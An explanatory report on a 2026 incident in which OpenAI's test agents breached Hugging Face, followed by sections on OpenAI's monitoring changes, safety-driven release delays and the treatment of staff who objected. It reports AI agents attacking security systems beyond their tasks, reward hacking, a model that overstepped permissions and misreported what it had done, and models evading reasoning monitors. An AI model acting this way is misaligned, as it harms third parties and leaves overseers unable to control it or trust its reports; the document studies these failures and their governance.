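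In early July, OpenAI blocked the known weaknesses, but the same models went back to the same test with their behaviour unchanged. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that even after the breach it "initially understood the Hugging Face incident primarily as a security issue". In its technical report, OpenAI accepts that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. It also promises to settle which teams must respond and who can pause a test, which implies that it had no clear answer to either question.

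IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also concludes that gaps in monitoring and governance led OpenAI to miss warning signs despite evidence of suspicious behaviour. That seems fair, although "missed" is too lenient a word for the June 27 decision, since the responders had found the activity and understood much of it.

### Did the schedule outweigh caution?

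The executives' reply to the two employees is the only direct evidence that a release date affected how carefully OpenAI watched its tests. Responsible AI staff at other companies told Ali and colleagues about similar replies.

However, the emails date from months before the breach, so the executives were not responding to the June or July alerts. It is also unclear which tests the executives were discussing. OpenAI says that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype "not intended for release", which only a small number of its staff used. Nobody therefore had a release date for that model to protect.

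That statement weakens the schedule explanation but doesn't rule it out. OpenAI was running the same hacking tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model for customers, and some GPT-5.6 agents took part in the breach. The models also shared the package server. If executives declined to pay for better monitoring because they were rushing to release one model, the research prototype would have gone unwatched too. A prototype can also create deadline pressure if researchers need its results before they can begin the next training run.

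The quick restart on July 7 fits either account, since staff may have been in a hurry or may have believed that the repair had worked. OpenAI gives no reasons, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticized the technical report for including essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The company says it is reviewing its response process separately. The outside review doesn't give the reasons either, because Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. According to Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, OpenAI fired three researchers in October, two of whom had been involved in the investigation.

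Government investigators could find out more. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that focusing on the models' behaviour would help OpenAI build its defence. They want the inquiries to examine how the company designed the test environment and what its managers decided. The most useful documents would be the on-call messages from June 27 and any records OpenAI made when it restarted the tests.

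Until such records appear, divided responsibility is the best-supported explanation for why nobody stopped the tests in time. Pressure to release may explain why so few alerts reached the responders.

### Normalization of deviance

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the phrase "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) to describe how people who work with a fault for long enough can stop seeing it as a fault. The book studies the space shuttle that broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in a booster rocket had failed in the cold. Engineers had found damage to these seals after earlier flights, though the design did not allow for any. But the shuttle came home safely each time, and the engineers and managers gradually came to accept more damage, mostly while following the rules.

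The idea fits June 27 quite well. Agents were using a server in a way OpenAI had never intended, and the test continued even though responders knew. Otherwise the idea fits poorly. Normalization requires the same people to see a fault repeatedly without suffering for it. NASA's engineers had years of flights, while OpenAI had about six weeks between the May observation and the breach, and different people may have handled each event. When responders found the more serious compromise on July 5, they treated it as an emergency. Nobody had told leaders about the message board, so they could not have grown used to it.

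Another of Vaughan's terms, structural secrecy, describes this last problem better. It means that an organization's division into teams and levels can keep people from seeing a whole problem, even if nobody is hiding anything.

Normalization may have happened earlier, among the people who train models. They are used to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its trainers did not intend, and researchers who see it every week have some reason to regard one more case as routine. OpenAI calls reward hacking a long-standing problem and says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has observed. Most of the cheating is fairly mild, such as finding the answer on a public website. After the breach, OpenAI reviewed its records and found that cheating had risen over the training runs behind the research prototype and that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their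 tasks.

What the responders wrote on June 27 would help show whether Vaughan's phrase applies. It does if they let the test run because agents were always doing this kind of thing. If they had never seen such behaviour before and misjudged it, they made an ordinary mistake.

### What OpenAI changed, and the cost

OpenAI described its changes in two documents in August. Some of the changes were already in use, but those that dealt most directly with who knew what and who could make decisions were still unfinished.

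| Weakness in May–July | Change | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring did not cover every test | Automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Required |
| On-call staff let a test continue | Teams should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | In use for the most serious alerts |
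| Leaders did not know about the message board | Severity levels that determine when staff must escalate a problem | In development |
| Several teams each saw part of the problem | A list of teams that must take part in the response | Promised |
| It was unclear who could stop or restart a test | Written rules on who decides | Promised |
| Staff could not quickly find and stop every affected test | Company-wide tools for stopping tests by model, agent or type | In development |

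The 30-minute rule is the most important of these for triage because it makes stopping the default when staff are unsure. Activity should now stop unless the safety, security and research teams can conclusively show that the alert was a false positive. In June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The alert was correct, since the agents were probing the network. If the system had classed it as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff would have been expected to pause the test under the new rule, even if they saw little danger.

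The rule still depends on people following it. Teams are "expected" to pause, but OpenAI does not say what happens if they don't, or how senior someone must be to restart a test. The company is working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if the staff it alerts don't respond.

OpenAI says that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company tuned its methods with hindsight, so detecting this incident is an easy test. An extra day's warning would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and the June alert had already come two weeks before the breach.

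The last row of the table reflects a difficulty OpenAI had during the clean-up. By July 23, staff had reported that everything using the research prototype's family of models was shut down, but on July 29 they found another version still running. Even with the whole company trying to stop these models, shutting them down took more than a week from the discovery of the breach.

The changes slowed OpenAI's research. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many training runs and tests for its next model, Astra, were waiting to move to more secure systems. Safety and alignment work was to move first. OpenAI also delayed releases later in the year. It said that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total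 in money or days.

It did give a figure for monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing as the model activity it watches. If OpenAI had to add monitoring without using more computing, it would have to cut the monitored research by about a sixth. The figure varies widely between jobs and doesn't apply to all of OpenAI's computing.

Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The same article quotes OpenAI as saying that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The company was also responding to early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. The decisions of June and July therefore don't account for the whole cost. But stopping the test on June 27 would probably have done little more than delay one set of results.

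## Releases delayed or limited for safety in 2026

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because of the model's results in alignment tests. Safety concerns that year also led OpenAI to limit access to the previous Astra model, Anthropic to delay training its next model, and the Chinese company Moonshot to remove hacking material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro.

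### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its programming agent, Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). It was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two areas. The first was honesty, because it didn't always tell users the truth about what it had and hadn't done. The second was what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", because it pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

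Suppose a user asks an agent to draft a reply to an angry customer. If the agent sends the reply and then tells the user it only saved a draft, it has failed in both ways.

Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, adds that it had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI needed to balance this persistence against unauthorized behaviour. The fault was closely tied to the model's main selling point. A persistent agent looks for ways around obstacles, which is useful when it hits a broken link but dangerous when the obstacle is a permission check.

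OpenAI dropped the release of this model and turned to making future models safer. Some reports called the decision a delay, but OpenAI did not plan to repair the model and launch it later.

Having a recent model on sale made it easier for OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two other GPT-6 models the week before. OpenAI had also kept an earlier version ready before the GPT-4o launch in 2024, in case of alarming results.

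The testers also had GPT-6 Astra as a baseline. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes it as the company's most aligned model to date. In one test, based on the Hugging Face breach, researchers gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this 56% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. If a new version does worse than the old one on the same test, staff have a reason to object even if nobody has agreed on a passing score. The testers who felt uneasy about ChatGPT's flattering update in April 2025 had no such comparison.

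### What OpenAI's rules required

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework deals mainly with dangerous capabilities. If a model reaches the "High" level in one of them, OpenAI must not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently" minimize the risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

For hacking, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

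- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and it slowed the model's development and release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a frontier company had committed to such a step because of hacking risks. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that the model had reached the Critical level. In one test against a well-protected browser, GPT-6 Astra built an attack that could run commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

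OpenAI went ahead with a release despite the Critical rating, judging in the same post that its safeguards were now good enough. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities, and it warned other users that its safety checks might sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

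One concern remained open at release. Astra models could sometimes evade the monitors that read their written reasoning when researchers told them to. OpenAI said it took the trend seriously and was still investigating, which amounts to a triage decision to watch the problem.

The framework therefore delayed GPT-6 Astra by several weeks and changed who could use which features. But OpenAI itself decided whether the model had crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards were sufficient, and the second decision left a lot of room for judgement.

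The framework's role in the GPT-6.1 decision is less direct. The April 2025 version sets no limit on how often a model may lie about its work. But OpenAI argues in *Path to Astra* that a model with Critical hacking skills could cause severe harm without a malicious user, so it must meet "a very high standard for alignment". If OpenAI applied this reasoning to GPT-6.1 Astra, a greater tendency to exceed instructions was a good reason to block the launch. The company's 2025 promise to treat deception as launch-blocking was another.

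OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It presumably judged that this model met the standard GPT-6.1 had missed, although the release alone doesn't show how much more honest or obedient the model is. OpenAI does not seem to have met the standard by making the model weaker. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that, with safeguards switched off, both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run.

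OpenAI said in November that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. In this case, customers waited at most about two months longer than planned for an improved Astra.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic acted at an earlier stage, delaying pretraining of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's decisions on November 30 in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security before training those models. The delay was mainly intended to improve its models' alignment and the protection of their weights from theft. Amodei said the company had acted proactively and that no safety or security incident had prompted the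 delay.

A review before launch would come too late for some of these risks. Thieves could steal the weights as soon as they existed, and a badly aligned model could misbehave inside Anthropic before any customer used it.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Smaller-scale research continued during the training delay.

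The pause on releases lasts until Anthropic meets a condition, so its length depends on how much improvement the company demands. The training delay is expected to last until at least January. It could be extended, but once January arrives, researchers with computers ready to use will have a reason to call the work finished.

No long-standing commitment required Anthropic to delay the training run. In February 2026, the company weakened an earlier promise to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios. Its argument concerned what would happen if one developer paused to add safety measures while others carried on. Nine months later, Anthropic delayed the run without waiting for its competitors to do the same. An actual delay is worth more than a promise the company might not keep, but Anthropic's leaders can end a voluntary delay at their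 own discretion, and without a rule, employees have less to appeal to if they think it is ending too soon.

### Less hacking material for Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

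The model therefore failed about twice as much of the test. But Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement over the model's predecessor, which had scored 33%. Much of the remaining skill may come from general programming ability, which Moonshot could hardly remove without ruining the product.

The 9.5-point drop caused by the measure means that attackers get less help, but so do people trying to find and fix flaws in their own software.

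Removing material from training makes particular sense for Moonshot because it publishes its models' weights. Once people have downloaded a model, its maker can't watch how they use it, tighten its filters or close accounts, as OpenAI can with GPT-6 Astra, so the maker has little opportunity to fix problems later. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing requests. Teaching it skills it never learned usually takes more work, though someone with enough hacking material could still do it.

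### What made these decisions possible

In June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with access approved customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*.

| Decision | Clearest cause | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 released in stages | A government request | Approval of more customers |
| GPT-6 Astra slowed and limited | A written threshold, after hacking tests | OpenAI's judgement that safeguards are sufficient |
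| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Worse results than its predecessor's | Nothing; OpenAI released a later model instead |
| Anthropic's training delay | Its leaders' choice of a higher standard | Better security and alignment, expected by January |
| Anthropic's pause on general releases | Its leaders' choice | Better misuse filters |
| Hacking material removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot's choice | Nothing, unless someone retrains the model |

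The written threshold mattered most for GPT-6 Astra, because under it OpenAI had committed in advance to stronger safeguards if a test produced a particular result. But in its August post on pacing development, OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face breach and the early evidence about Astra as separate developments that had made the work more urgent. Under the same rule, OpenAI might have responded more slowly or weakly if its agents had not just broken into another company.

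The clearest cause of the GPT-6.1 decision was a test showing that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its instructions, though a bad result doesn't always stop a launch. In August, OpenAI had made GPT-5.6 Sol a default ChatGPT model even though it did worse in simulated conversations about self-harm. The Astra result was much harder to dismiss because OpenAI had recently seen, in the July breach, what such behaviour could lead to.

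The effect of outside pressure is harder to separate from the other factors. Beaumont notes that OpenAI confirmed the GPT-6.1 decision a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, at a time when companies faced new demands to answer for misuse of their models. Such pressure could have made executives more willing to listen to their researchers, but they still needed the tests to know which model to hold back.

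In each of the OpenAI cases, the company's leaders also had to agree, since its Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations.

### Are the delays too short to matter?

Critics doubt that these decisions slowed anything much. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic had both adopted the mild word "pacing", and that neither was stopping. Anthropic said at the time that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

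The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, modelled Anthropic's six-week training delay. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports the group's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A figure that small is plausible because research continues during the delay. When Anthropic starts the run in January, it can use methods it didn't have in November, and its competitors will also have made progress.

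Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds 6–12 months. By those figures, Anthropic gave up about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. Both sides could be right, because if everyone else keeps going, Anthropic can lose ground to its competitors while dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time.

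The estimate also covers only one possible benefit of the delay. If six weeks of security work prevents someone from stealing the next model, the delay will have been worthwhile even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two days. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that Anthropic was also making other sacrifices, such as moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

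Other sceptics suspect that safety was a convenient reason to slow down. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that when Altman discussed a voluntary pause with staff in September, OpenAI was also short of computing power. Demand for Astra had led it to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A shortage might make slowing down more attractive, but it doesn't explain the GPT-6.1 decision very well. OpenAI could have offered the better model to a limited number of customers, but it instead gave up the improvement and admitted that the model was more deceptive than the last one.

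The decision may still have helped OpenAI's reputation, especially since it came the day before a meeting at which executives expected questions about safety. Jain answered that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe during internal development as well as after release, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI has also said it will push for international standards on when development should slow or stop, even if they hold back its models' capabilities. The dated test results and the researchers' recommendations to the decision-makers would be better evidence of OpenAI's motives than either statement.

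Lifland called Amodei's plans a step in the right direction but wanted a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wrote, however, that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts his optimism about building AI safely more than he argues for it.

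Much of their disagreement is about how long the unfinished safety work will take. Engineers can do a lot in six weeks to protect a model's weights, because they largely know how. Lifland expects that making superintelligent AI reliably safe would require a slowdown of many years. If that is right, neither company has yet delayed anything for long enough.

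## What happened to staff who objected

Most AI company staff who objected publicly to safety decisions between 2024 and 2026 lost or left their jobs. Some got a company policy changed or a few faults patched, but none of the objections described below is known to have stopped a launch.

### Jan Leike and OpenAI's exit agreements

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the company's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Both left in the week of the GPT-4o launch in May 2024. Leike first posted only "I resigned" (Fortune, 2024). A few days later, he wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Fortune, October 2024). He also said his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had publicly promised it 20% of what the company had secured by mid-2023.

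Leike objected to how OpenAI set priorities, so no single fix could have satisfied him. Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company broke up the Superalignment team and moved its members to other groups. Later that month, the board set up a Safety and Security Committee, which at first included Altman. In September 2024, OpenAI made the committee independent of management and said it could delay a launch. These changes gave the committee more formal power, though OpenAI didn't say that Leike's departure had led to them.

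Leike joined Anthropic. Fortune reported that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team. Murati left that autumn.

Many former employees couldn't speak as freely as Leike did. Days after he resigned, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticize the company or reveal the promise. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who later described the Bing test in India, refused to sign and was prepared to give up equity worth about $1.7 million.

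Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the clause and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and carried his signature. He may have signed them without noticing the clause, but somebody at OpenAI had drafted and used it. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI said it would drop the clause and release former staff from the promise, unless the promise was mutual.

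OpenAI could make this change quickly because no launch depended on it. But the clause could have kept people quiet even if the company never enforced it, since someone deciding whether to speak could not know whether it would. Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

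### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, raised a safety problem through several internal and external channels over about three months. In December 2023, he told Microsoft that he had found a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's image generator, Copilot Designer. Microsoft told him to report it to OpenAI. He then posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI to withdraw the model. He later deleted the letter and says Microsoft's lawyers had told him to.

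In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and to Washington state's attorney general, and in March to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board. By then he was complaining more broadly that Designer produced violent and sexualized pictures even when users hadn't asked for them, and that its Android app was rated suitable for all ages. He wanted Microsoft to take the tool offline until it had better safeguards, or at least to change the rating and warn users.

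Microsoft and OpenAI both said that the technique he reported in December did not bypass their safety filters. That may be true, but it doesn't address the later complaint, because a tool that produces a disturbing picture from an ordinary prompt is faulty whether or not anyone has bypassed a filter.

CNBC reported on the March letters and reproduced some of the pictures. Two days later, it found that Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts in its article, including "pro choice" and "four twenty", and that Designer now refused to draw children playing with assault rifles. The prompt "car accident" still produced gory scenes. Microsoft prioritized the blocked prompts after the publicity, but it did not meet Jones's request to withdraw the tool.

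### Why OpenAI fired three safety researchers

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in the last days of September or on October 1, 2026. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

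OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled or which policies they broke. The table lists OpenAI's statements alongside the researchers'. These statements come mainly from the researchers' letter and two news reports, NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

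| Question | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI fire them? | Each broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | The stated reasons were pretexts, and OpenAI was punishing them for their safety work |
| Was it about METR? | The violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator | OpenAI told Korbak, verbally and without details, that it was about how he communicated with METR |
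| Did they leak? | It suspected Balesni of sharing company secrets, by his account of the exit call | They never shared confidential information outside their jobs |
| What about the executive's email? | It has given no public details | Wang had been given access for recruiting, and opened a sensitive message by accident |
| Can staff still raise concerns? | "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns" | Former colleagues are now afraid to speak |

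The two sides agree on more than their statements suggest. OpenAI gave Nolan (2026) no direct comment for *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, but the article quotes an earlier statement about "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Wang accepts that she opened an email meant for an executive. Korbak and colleagues say that she had already asked the IT department to remove her access, that the two inboxes appeared as one, and that she told the executive within minutes. If so, OpenAI could truthfully say that she had accessed sensitive information, but Wang could still fairly call this a poor reason to fire her.

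The dispute over contact with outsiders is harder to judge. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Greenblatt was one of the three outsiders who wrote the independent review of the breach. According to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026), OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert.

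Disappearing messages are an ordinary precaution among people who work on security, but they are also a good way to hide a leak. The messages that could show who is right may be gone from the chats.

OpenAI had good reason to protect its model designs, which competitors and foreign governments want. In October an engineer at the company was accused of bugging an executive meeting room, and pleaded not guilty. But Korbak and colleagues say OpenAI was still writing its rules on working with outside investigators during the investigation. Balesni was also trying to get several companies to promise not to build models that people can't monitor. He says he discussed this work with directors and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

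On September 1, The Information published an article about a technique that might make OpenAI's Astra models harder to monitor. The researchers also deny leaking this, and point out that the article undermined their negotiations with other companies.

In April 2024, OpenAI fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a safety planning document with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive, which he considered normal practice. He had also sent the board a memo criticizing OpenAI's security, and said the company cited it when firing him. OpenAI said the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

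The two episodes are similar enough to suggest that OpenAI and its safety researchers have long disagreed about what the researchers may show outsiders. They don't show that the stated reasons for either set of dismissals were a pretext. Showing that would require knowing whether OpenAI has fired employees for the same conduct who hadn't raised safety concerns.

On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them. According to Constantin, they also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and wanted answers by November 13.

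### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI two days after the dismissals became public. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch covered his departure and reported no connection between the two. Robinson wrote in an essay in The Atlantic that he had spent three and a half years at OpenAI. He had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches.

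Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were getting bigger as systems became more capable.

The case for iterative deployment is good when failures are small and reversible, but it weakens as each failure does more damage. If better safeguards halve the number of failures but each one does ten times as much harm, total harm rises fivefold.

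*OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* ("Veteran of 12 OpenAI launches resigns in protest"), a Chinese retelling of the essay by 华尔街见闻, gives an example from after the Hugging Face breach, when OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards. A monitor raised an alarm during a training run but did not shut the model down, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule for the most serious alerts applied, they missed the limit by two hours.

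Robinson wrote that, to his knowledge, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or running a nuclear reactor. Staff were too rushed to consider major changes. He wanted AI companies to borrow methods from those industries and, before building much stronger models, to learn how to make sure models behave safely when nobody is watching. He concluded that the push for safety would have to come from outside the companies.

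OpenAI replied that it continued to improve its safety measures. It had just shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its test results, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company fixes problems only after a failure. Robinson's complaint about expertise is easier to check, since OpenAI could show whom it has hired.

### Whom the law protects

Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, wrote on X that California law protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report internally. He added, in a passage Nolan quotes, that it does not protect those who go to "private third parties or the press". METR and Redwood Research are private third parties. Bullock thought the law probably shouldn't cover such disclosures, but he withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had been right to fire the three.

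California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) added protections for AI staff in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate.

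The employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

- The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.
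- The company has broken the Act, which among other things requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. This rule matters in disputes like the one at OpenAI, where each side gives a different reason for the dismissal.

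The table applies these conditions to problems that staff at AI companies have faced, assuming a safety employee in California reported each one to the attorney general.

| Problem | Would SB 53 protect the report? |
|---|---|
| A large developer skips a test that its own framework requires | Probably, as a breach of the Act |
| Nobody is properly monitoring agents that can hack | Possibly, if the danger is specific and large enough |
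| A chatbot reinforces users' delusions | Probably not, because the harm is spread over many separate conversations |
| An image tool undresses people in photos | Probably not |

An older Californian law fills part of this gap. It protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government or a manager. Someone at a company like Meta could rely on it if they thought a chatbot's behaviour towards children broke consumer protection law, but not if they thought the behaviour was harmful yet legal.

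Jones would have gained little from SB 53 even if he had worked in California. He tested Designer in his own time, the pictures were not a catastrophic risk, and the law doesn't protect posts on LinkedIn.

SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously. The company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and give its officers and directors a summary every quarter. These rules make it harder for a company to drop a reported problem without telling anyone.

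### Did any objection change a product?

Jones came closest to succeeding, since Microsoft blocked specific prompts after he went public. In the other cases, the objector left and the plan usually continued. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring said nothing changed.

KFGO, an American radio station, summarized reports that in February 2026 OpenAI fired a top safety executive who had opposed the planned release of AI erotica in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". A researcher resigned the same month over advertising in ChatGPT, because she saw "a potential for manipulating users".

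Other staff left over concerns broader than any one product. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, left Anthropic that same week with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). NPR reports that another Anthropic researcher resigned after the Hugging Face breach, partly because of what a rival's agents had done.

Staff may have had more influence as a group. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for a slowdown, including 394 from OpenAI, according to Korbak and colleagues. OpenAI slowed the development of Astra the next month, and Anthropic delayed a training run in November. Both companies had other reasons for these decisions, so the letter's effect is uncertain, but it showed executives how many of the people they depend on wanted them to slow down.

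The best-known objectors are also a poor sample of all objectors. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after staff brought their bosses bad test results and the bosses agreed with them. Nobody had to resign, so the public heard only about the decision. Companies may settle many smaller problems this way without publicity, which would make objecting look more futile than it is.

### Which problems people will risk raising

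An employee who takes a concern outside the usual channels may lose a salary, equity and the chance to work on the problem. That risk makes sense only for a danger that seems both serious and provable. The testers who felt that ChatGPT's April 2025 update was slightly off had no measurements to support their concern and no catastrophe to warn of, and few people would give up a career over a feeling about tone. SB 53 strengthens this tendency, because it protects reports of catastrophic risk better than reports of harms that are smaller but far more common.

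Staff who object as a group face less risk. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a right to warn the public. The four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. Two years later, a company would have had to punish hundreds of its own staff to punish everyone who had signed the call for a slowdown. Similarly, in Austin's model, missed deadlines lose their stigma when many people miss them.

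A petition suits a general demand such as slowing down, but not a specific flaw known to only three people, who are easy to identify.

A confidential survey could measure how many staff know where to report such a flaw and how many expect to keep their jobs after reporting one. The researchers' claim that their former colleagues are now afraid is weaker evidence, because they made it after leaving and had an interest in making it. Robinson published his criticism within days of the dismissals, though he was resigning anyway.

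Any chilling effect would probably be strongest in work that requires outside help. A researcher can still report a failed test to a manager, but one who wants METR's opinion on an odd result now has to guess how much OpenAI allows them to say. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. In the internal memo that NPR describes, an OpenAI research leader "strongly" agreed with their recommendations.

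## How far self-reports and insider accounts can be trusted

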